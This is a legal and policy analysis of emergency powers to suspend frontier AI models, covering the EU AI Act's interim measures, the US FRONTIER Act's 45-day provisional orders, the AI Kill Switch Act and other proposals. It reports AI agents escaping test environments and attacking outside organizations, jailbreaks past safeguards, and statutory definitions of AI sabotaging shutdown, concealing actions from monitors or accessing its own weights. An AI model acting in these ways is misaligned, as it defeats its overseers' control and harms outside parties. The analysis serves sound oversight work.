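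Legislators could also have created the power themselves in the amendments they adopted in July 2026. Those amendments gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and they anticipate decisions to restrict or withdraw those systems. The AI Office could use these powers against the ChatGPT or Claude apps if either broke the Act's rules. The amendments gave it no similar power over the models themselves, which other companies use directly through developer access.

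The Commission could point out that a committee of national representatives approved the regulation. It could also argue that the Act already lets it seek a model's withdrawal and fine a company that refuses, so an interim order would speed up a result that legislators intended to be possible. A court might accept these arguments, particularly in a real emergency, but a company would have a good chance of overturning an order on this ground alone, however strong the evidence of danger.

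The Commission knew about the objection before it adopted the regulation. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft Article 5(3) whose wording matches the final text. After the consultation, the Commission extended the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days but left the interim power unchanged.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

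OpenAI and Anthropic might be the first companies to face these powers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape.

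The Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic by December 6. Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. On the wording of Article 5(3), the Commission could therefore still order interim measures against either company, but only until it opened a case.

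An order would be hard to justify. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would also have to explain why the matter was urgent about five months after the Hugging Face attack. It could show urgency if it learned that either company was still running similar tests without adequate containment.

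Keeping a model off the European market would also do little about this kind of danger. The agents attacked outside organizations from the companies' own test environments, and a company could continue such tests on a model that no customer could use. An order to improve containment or pause certain tests would address the problem more directly. The word "including" in Article 5(3) leaves room for such an order, but it would raise the dispute over the research exemption.

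### TikTok Lite

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, expressly gives the Commission an interim power that avoids several of these problems. Under Article 70, the Commission can order interim measures during proceedings when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to a platform's users and a prima facie infringement. An order must last for a specified period, which the Commission can renew.

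The Commission threatened to use the power in April 2024 against TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the video app that TikTok had just introduced in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission worried that the program was addictive, and was especially concerned about children because TikTok had no effective way to check users' ages.

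On April 17 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its assessment of the program's risks. TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings, announced that it intended to suspend the rewards program across the EU, and gave the company until April 24 to argue against a suspension. TikTok voluntarily suspended the rewards on April 24. In August it agreed to withdraw the program from the EU permanently and not to replace it with anything similar. The Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case 105 days after opening it.

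The Commission got what it wanted without issuing an interim order, so no court examined its evidence. It argued that TikTok had launched a risky feature without first doing the risk assessment the law required, and it had published no proof that the feature had made anyone addicted. Showing within a few days that a document is missing is much easier than showing that a feature is harmful. The same may be true under the AI Act, where a developer that skipped a required risk assessment would be an easier target than one that did the assessment and released a dangerous model anyway.

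TikTok also had little reason to fight. The program was new, operated in two countries and was separate from the main app, so TikTok lost little by suspending it. A company whose main model was at stake would have more reason to resist, and its customers would lose much more while it negotiated.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT in 2023 concerned data protection, not dangerous capabilities. It is relevant because a European regulator restricted a widely used AI product before finishing its investigation, and the full course of the case is known.

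On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. On March 30, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted alone under an urgent procedure and ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's board ratified the order in April. EU data protection law expressly lets national authorities temporarily limit processing, so the order did not raise the doubts about legal authority that Article 5(3) does.

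The Garante gave four main reasons. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done in response, and it blocked access from Italy almost at once. Blocking by country would not have satisfied Commerce's order of June 2026, which was based on users' nationality.

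OpenAI's executives met the Garante by video on April 5. On April 11 the authority listed what the company had to do by April 30 for the order to be lifted:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data;
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, ways to correct or delete their data and to object to its use;
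- ask users in Italy to confirm their age.

Other conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign and submit a plan for a proper age-checking system, which it would introduce by the end of September.

ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after it went offline, though the Garante continued its investigation. OpenAI had not met every condition literally. It said it could not yet correct the model's false statements about people and offered to delete the data instead, which the Garante accepted for the time being. Most of the conditions were notices, forms and settings that an official could check on the website, but a regulator worried about what a model can do could seldom set such simple conditions.

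The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the block's effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Search and traffic data indicated that people had turned to tools for bypassing the block. The quick recovery suggests that the block did these programmers little lasting harm, partly because it was easy to evade. Anyone seeking to misuse a dangerous model could evade a national block in the same way.

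The full review took much longer than the order. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had not been transparent, had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 breach and had lacked age checks. If the restriction had lasted until that decision, ChatGPT would have been unavailable in Italy for almost 21 months. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

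The court was ruling on the fine, so the annulment does not show that the 2023 order was mistaken. OpenAI had complied with the order and negotiated an end to it, so the Garante never had to defend it before a judge.

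## The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power over AI models. The power would resemble the European Commission's, but with a time limit, a hearing and a test for lifting an order. The Secretary could restrict a frontier model on a preliminary judgment that it is dangerous, but the restriction would lapse within 45 days unless a full finding followed. Courts could do very little about the order in the meantime.

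Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. They drew it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Most of the bill concerns published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. In a statement released by Trahan's office, cosponsor Erin Houchin cited an AI system, evidently OpenAI's, that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

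### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the figure at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, even though better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Section 8 would not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer operations than the threshold.

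The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
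- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or a user.

The single-incident rule matters most for cybercrime. If a jailbreak helped criminals commit 5,000 thefts of $300,000 each, the total loss would be $1.5 billion, but no theft would come close to the threshold. The Secretary would have to argue that the thefts formed one campaign.

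The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that people can get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose model. Anthropic's argument in June that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 would not have fitted this exclusion. Anthropic could still have argued that Fable 5's help was "publicly available" because anyone could get the same help from a competitor. The drafters should settle whether other AI models count, because developers will probably make this argument in most disputes about a jailbreak.

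An *imminent* catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one. Those words describe the risk, not the harm, so a model that exists today and might help cause a disaster next year arguably poses a present risk. On that reading, "imminent" would exclude almost nothing. In the 1979 pesticide case, by contrast, the judge asked whether serious harm was substantially likely during the months a hearing would take. A court might read a similar limit into section 8, but Congress could simply add one to the text.

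Section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to weigh what users would lose. Elsewhere in the bill, outside auditors weigh a model's benefits against its risks when they judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough. EPA lost the dinoseb case because it had hardly examined growers' losses, but a software company that lost access to a model under a section 8 order would have a weaker legal basis for the same complaint.

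### The evidence needed for a first order

The Secretary can issue a provisional order after making only a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, whereas a lasting restriction requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. The bill doesn't specify how much evidence a preliminary determination requires, and the Secretary can act before anyone has prepared a technical assessment.

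Even the later finding may not require a technical assessment. Commerce must apply its own published testing methods if any are relevant, but section 8 does not require it to publish any. Requiring it to publish them would close this gap and let developers know in advance which results could lead to an order, which nobody knew in June.

The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but appoints that official and can overrule them. Section 8 does not mention CAISI, the part of Commerce that already tests frontier models. Howard Lutnick, who issued the June order, would also have made the final decision under the bill.

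Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps if the risk is too imminent, but must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and then promptly offer a chance to fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so a Secretary might claim that 90 minutes by telephone, which Anthropic reportedly got in June, was enough.

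The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain an independent verification organization, an outside auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the auditor determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

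The 72 hours start only when the auditor makes its determination, so a hesitant auditor could take weeks after the first warning sign. However, Commerce must revoke the license of an auditor whose approved models turn out to be inadequately safe, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives auditors a reason to refer doubtful cases early.

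The Secretary can ignore a referral or issue an order without one. An order that followed a referral would have some of the outside support that a grand jury's indictment gave the suspension in *Mallen*, so judges would have more reason to trust it. Smaller frontier developers would not need to retain such an auditor.

### The clock

A provisional order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the developer. These deadlines follow:

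- **Day 10:** the last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing.
- **30 days after the request:** the Secretary must have held the hearing and made a decision.
- **7 days after the decision:** the provisional order lapses, so the Secretary has a week to replace it with a final order.
- **Day 45:** the provisional order lapses in any case.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

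The provisional order ends on the earliest of these dates, so a developer can shorten it by requesting a hearing quickly. If the developer requests one on day 1, the decision comes by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision can come as late as day 40, and the order can last until the 45-day limit.

Under section 8, the order would lapse if the Secretary hasn't decided by day 45, and no final order could follow. By contrast, when FDA misses its deadline for answering a drug company, the trial stays stopped.

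The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. Otherwise, the Secretary could issue one provisional order after another and never make a finding. This limit may be weak for AI, since researchers keep finding new jailbreaks and each is arguably a new fact.

At the hearing, Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a standard that section 8 does not define. It must also give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on. The bill makes no exception to this duty for classified material, although it lets the Secretary redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex. One press report suggested that officials relied in June on intelligence about Chinese access to Fable 5. Under the bill, they would have had to share that intelligence with Anthropic or leave it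 out of their case.

The Secretary may appoint an officer to conduct the hearing, and the bill does not bar someone who took part in the original decision. That officer would be judging a decision by the head of the Commerce Department. Review inside an agency can work, as it did for Vanda when FDA's leaders re-examined a hold and lifted it, but those leaders were reviewing their subordinates' work.

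A developer that has fixed the problem can instead ask the Secretary to rescind the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. Every order must state criteria for rescission and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind an order once the developer meets those criteria, or once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. Nothing prevents a Secretary from choosing criteria that no developer could meet, such as safeguards that nobody can bypass. The developer would then have to rely mainly on the second ground for rescission.

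### What judges could do

No court could review, suspend or limit a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, and a developer could not force the Secretary to do so. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45, no court would decide whether it had been lawful.

The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception clearly covers challenges to the law itself. It is less clear whether a company could use it to challenge a single order, for example by arguing that the Secretary had skipped notice without good reason or was punishing the company for its political views.

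After a final order, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can block it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Either side then has 30 days to appeal.

The limits on review become harder to defend when the government enforces an order. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful one could bring up to 10 years in prison. If the Attorney General shows that a company has violated a provisional order, the court must issue an injunction or similar order, and it cannot consider whether the provisional order was valid. Criminal defendants apparently could not raise invalidity as a defense either. In *Touby*, two justices considered the right to raise that defense essential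 to upholding temporary drug bans, so a prosecution over a provisional order would be open to a serious constitutional challenge.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping judges out at first, since a developer might publish model weights that nobody could recall if a court wrongly lifted an order. But the bill already addresses this danger for final orders, which stay in force during a lawsuit unless a judge intervenes. Congress could allow early review on the same terms and tell judges not to suspend an order before ruling on it. This would lose little protection and give the Secretary a reason to prepare a defensible case from the start.

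### The June order on this clock

Suppose section 8 had been law in June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had both passed the computing threshold, and Lutnick had served a provisional order on June 12. Anthropic would have had until June 22 to request a hearing, and the order would have lapsed by July 27.

Lutnick withdrew the June order on June 30, its 18th day. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, the decision would not have been due until July 12. Lutnick could not have issued a final order while that request was pending, and no court could have heard an ordinary challenge without a final order.

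A judge could have become involved before June 30 only if Lutnick had rushed the hearing or, if Anthropic had not asked for one, issued a final order on June 23. He would have had no reason to do either, because the provisional order would have stayed in force until late July. Even if Anthropic had sued on June 23, the court would have had until July 3 just to set a schedule. The order would therefore almost certainly have ended before any court reviewed it, as the actual order did. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued on day 11, could have raised only a constitutional claim.

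Outside the courts, Anthropic would have been much better off:

| | June 2026 | Section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | None in the letter | The preliminary basis for the order and the circumstances that create the risk |
| Warning | Phone calls whose content the two sides dispute | Notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, or a written explanation of why there was no time |
| Evidence | Conversations and a report that Anthropic obtained | Everything the Secretary relied on, if Anthropic requested a hearing |
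| Hearing | None | A decision within 30 days of the request, with the burden of proof on Commerce |
| Way out | A license application that could not contest the finding | Written criteria for rescission, and a reply to any request within 14 days |
| End date | "Until further notice" | July 27 at the latest, unless Commerce made a full finding |

Under the bill, Congress would have received a copy of the order by June 15, three days before four House members wrote to ask how Commerce planned to lift it. The public might have learned less, because the bill requires Commerce to publish final orders and rescissions but not provisional orders.

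Commerce would also have had to show that its evidence met the definition of catastrophic risk. Officials' fear that the jailbreak could expose the full abilities of Mythos might have supported a preliminary determination, but it would have been a weak basis for a finding. To keep the models restricted after July 27, Commerce would have needed to test that suspicion or produce other evidence.

Section 8 also lets the Secretary issue a narrower order that restricts particular uses, users or means of access, or that depends on whether certain safeguards are in place. Lutnick could have allowed Fable 5 to stay online for everything except cybersecurity tasks, or until a set date while Anthropic built a new filter. An order suspending only deployment would probably have let testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute keep their access, because the bill's definition of deployment excludes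 giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it.

### Modified and derived models

Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, an order covers more than the model it names. It extends to any version made by changing the model's weights, whether through further training, merging with another model, or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). It also extends to any model developed afterwards and trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing a request).

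The rule stops a developer from escaping an order by retraining a model slightly and releasing it under a new name. But it also covers repaired versions until the Secretary narrows or rescinds the order. Anthropic fixed the June problem with a separate classifier, but other flaws may require changes to the model itself.

The rule on derived models could affect far more products. A developer that trains its next models on an existing model's answers could have that whole generation suspended, including small models that never acquired the dangerous ability and are far below the computing threshold. The bill does not define "substantial part" or specify whether a model still in training when the order arrives counts as developed afterwards.

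The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A rival that had independently copied the model through distillation could keep using its copy, as could a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. The order would therefore tightly restrict a developer that keeps its models on its own servers but do little about copies of an open-weight model.

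The Secretary can exempt harmless modified or derived models in each order, but would have to remember to do so in an emergency. Congress could write the exemption into the law, so that the restrictions end for such a model once tests show that it lacks the ability that prompted the order. The developer has the strongest reason to run those tests quickly.

### Could Commerce still send an export-control letter?

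Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls it the "exclusive means" of doing so. Officials could not rely on another law unless it expressly referred to section 8, and a developer could ask the court to block any action that broke this rule.

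Whether this would have stopped the June letter depends on why it was sent. Lutnick cited powers over emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence, and neither requires a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. Even if the bill became law, a Secretary could send the same letter, cite foreign military intelligence and argue that section 8 was irrelevant.

Anthropic's best reply would have been that the clause covers any action taken "in substantial part" because of a catastrophic risk, whatever law officials cite. David Sacks's post comparing the jailbreak to giving someone a cyberweapon would have helped prove that such a risk motivated the action. But the letter gave no reasons, and officials who knew about the clause would be more careful in public. It is difficult to prove in court that a government's stated reason is not its real one.

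The clause also gives officials an incentive to play down the danger. If they claim that a model threatens a $2 billion disaster, they face the 45-day limit, the hearing and the burden of proof, but if they claim only that it might help foreign spies or cause $500 million in damage, they can use export law, which has no deadline or hearing. Export law becomes more attractive as their evidence of catastrophe gets weaker. Officials can also use it against any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the exclusivity clause protects only frontier models.

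A developer would still benefit, because the ban on early judicial review covers only provisional orders. The company could go to court immediately to argue that the Secretary had used an export-control letter as a safety order to evade section 8. It would reach a judge faster that way than by challenging an order issued under that section.

Congress could close the gap by making section 8 the only authority for any order that removes a frontier model from general use because of its capabilities, whatever the stated ground. Commerce could still control exports of weights, where its legal case in June was strongest, but could not use the same law to shut down a public service.

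The clause would do little about informal pressure, because a company that has agreed to a government request has little reason to ask a court to declare it unenforceable. OpenAI, for example, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's status

*What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects endorsements made after the bill's introduction. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had doubted the legality of the June letter, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. The Alliance for a Better Future praised its "meaningful emergency response authority". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought that outside evaluation would build capacity beyond rushed action by the executive branch. The sponsor chose these statements, so they reveal little about how much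 opposition exists. Most also concern audits and state law more than section 8.

The main dispute has been over the bill's effect on state law. The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the advocacy group Public Knowledge began supporting the bill after the sponsors narrowed this provision. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready.

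ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to overriding state safeguards and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The lack of a whistleblower route matters for emergency orders because only auditors have a duty to refer an imminent risk, and an engineer inside the company may well see the danger first.

The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises the more practical problem of staffing. Commerce would need enough skilled staff to test a model, hold a hearing and write a finding within 45 days. An understaffed office would have to let some justified orders lapse or make findings it could not properly support. The deadline would still protect developers if Commerce could not meet it, but the public would lose the protection of any justified order that lapsed.

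Section 8 applies to any developer that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue. Obernolte describes the bill as focused on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but that description fits the audits rather than section 8.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and vote on it. Following the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add language on containing models. Section 8 would already allow restrictions on unsafe testing inside a company, but only after the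 Secretary had identified an imminent catastrophic risk.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July wording of section 8 may therefore change. The bill also has little time left, because it will expire if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

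## Other American proposals: the AI Kill Switch Act, a court-first draft and state plans

On July 23, 2026, the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give emergency power over AI to a different department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model, but only after an incident. Anthropic later drafted a bill that would make the government persuade a judge first, while Senate negotiators and the governor of California proposed powers that officials could use based on their own findings. None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026.

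### What counts as an incident

The Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would qualify, as long as it happened outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
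- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by subverting a monitor or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The figures in the second item are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's 50 people and $1 billion. The other three items have no minimum level of harm. An AI agent that left one step out of its activity log might count as having concealed an action from a monitor. The developer's main protection would then be the requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

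The Secretary probably could not have used this power against Fable 5 in June. Nobody had reported any harm, and the model had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. A jailbreak might count as loss of control under a broad reading, because a user who gets past the safeguards makes the model pursue a goal its developer did not intend. But Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and the definition excludes testing.

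### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Lieu cited the attack and the White House's recent restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as reasons for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The attack gave the bill urgency and publicity, but the sponsors had most likely settled its contents earlier, because the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13.

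That may explain why the bill might not cover the attack that its sponsors used to promote it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the incident occurred during an internal evaluation, which prompted models to attempt advanced cyberattacks. OpenAI could therefore argue that the exclusion for structured testing covers everything its agents did. The Secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so it is unclear whether that answer would succeed. The drafters could fix this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on computers outside the test.

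### A working off switch

The bill would also require companies to be able to carry out a shutdown. Within 90 days of its passage, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would have to write a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical means to:

- stop a model from running;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
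- shut the system down.

Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it.

The agency would have to consider requiring milder responses as well, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Commerce's June order required no such preparation, and customers like Legion LegalTech had to find their own replacements.

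This duty could be useful even if the Secretary never issued an order, because the technical means to stop the system were usually missing in the agentic incidents Perez studied.

The duty would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. CISA would have to update both definitions every year and could make them stricter, whereas Commerce could only raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Annual updates would matter because computing gets cheaper, so a model developed with the same amount of computing might be above the $100 million threshold one year and below it the next.

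To be covered, a company must also offer its technology through a hosted service or something similar. As under the FRONTIER Act, an order would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Orders without an end date

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then have to verify its compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic check. Preserving the evidence would help investigators, since early accounts of the Hugging Face attack were badly wrong about how many agents took part.

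The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to rule, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not rule in that time. A pilot who contests an emergency order also gets a ruling within five days, but from a judge at a separate agency.

The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days, without waiting for the Secretary's answer. It could therefore reach a judge much sooner than a developer challenging a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. But the court would have no deadline, and the bill does not specify how closely judges should examine the Secretary's evidence.

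The bill has no provision for ending an order. The Secretary would not have to set an end date, state what the company must fix, or review the order later. A company that repaired its model could argue that a shutdown was no longer proportionate, but if the repair took three months, the 60-day period for going to court would already have passed. Even the brief letter that took Anthropic's models offline explained how to apply for a license.

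The bill has no prison terms, but a company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. Other violations, such as failing to maintain an off switch, could cost up to $2 million a day. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing either penalty. The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering the defect. A company whose off switch failed in a real emergency might therefore owe nothing, even if the model kept running for weeks.

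### Anthropic's court-first draft

On June 10, two days before Commerce issued the export-control order, Anthropic published a framework in which it asked Congress to let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks, as Quartz (2026) reported. The company later turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16.

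According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to take its evidence to a federal court. Only a judge of the federal district court in Washington could order a suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

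The government's case would be hard to win. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Judges normally weigh both kinds of harm before issuing an injunction, so a court might do so anyway, but a developer could argue that Congress had deliberately left out the second kind. In the 1979 pesticide case, by contrast, the manufacturer had to show that EPA's conclusions had no foundation at all.

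Critics also doubted that Commerce would get good evidence. Developers would hire independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. These evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. A weak auditor might miss the danger, leaving Commerce with little evidence to show the judge.

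Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and criticizes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wrote that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions on state law, but Cimino offered only further discussion on the burden of proof.

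Anthropic's experience in June gives it a reasonable argument for making the government go to court first. A judge would have asked for the evidence that Commerce withheld, and on the public record Commerce would probably have lost. Fable 5's users would have avoided 18 days of disruption. But the model would have stayed online while officials tried to prove it was dangerous, even if they were right.

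Cimino compared the idea to how the law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that workplace law lets the government obtain a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. A similar order for AI would answer part of the criticism, because a judge could sign it quickly and hear from the developer soon afterwards. It would work only if the government had to prove less at that stage than at the end of the case. Mowshowitz prefers that the government take the model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

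Cimino also wrote that the new power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with barring every other agency from suspending a model. If export controls remained in force, Commerce could send another letter like the one in June without having to persuade a judge.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a September 11 Reuters report that relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and a person familiar with the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and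 companies could challenge its decision in federal court.

Combining the two could avoid the EU's difficulty in acting against a careful developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. If the Senate's blocking power depends on whether the model is unsafe, the government would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

In September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify models. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing a bill until disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

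### California's recommendations

On November 18 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a California law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists three main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
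- Companies would report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Newsom had ordered the review in September. Four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, advised the state agency that wrote the recommendations. The governor's office justified the recommendations partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The Hugging Face attack has thus influenced state as well as federal proposals.

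The governor's summary of the shutdown power includes no definition of an emergency, time limit or route of appeal. The legislature would have to settle these points and decide whether an order would apply only to use within California. Several leading developers have their headquarters there, so an order to one of them could take a model offline worldwide, as Commerce's order did.

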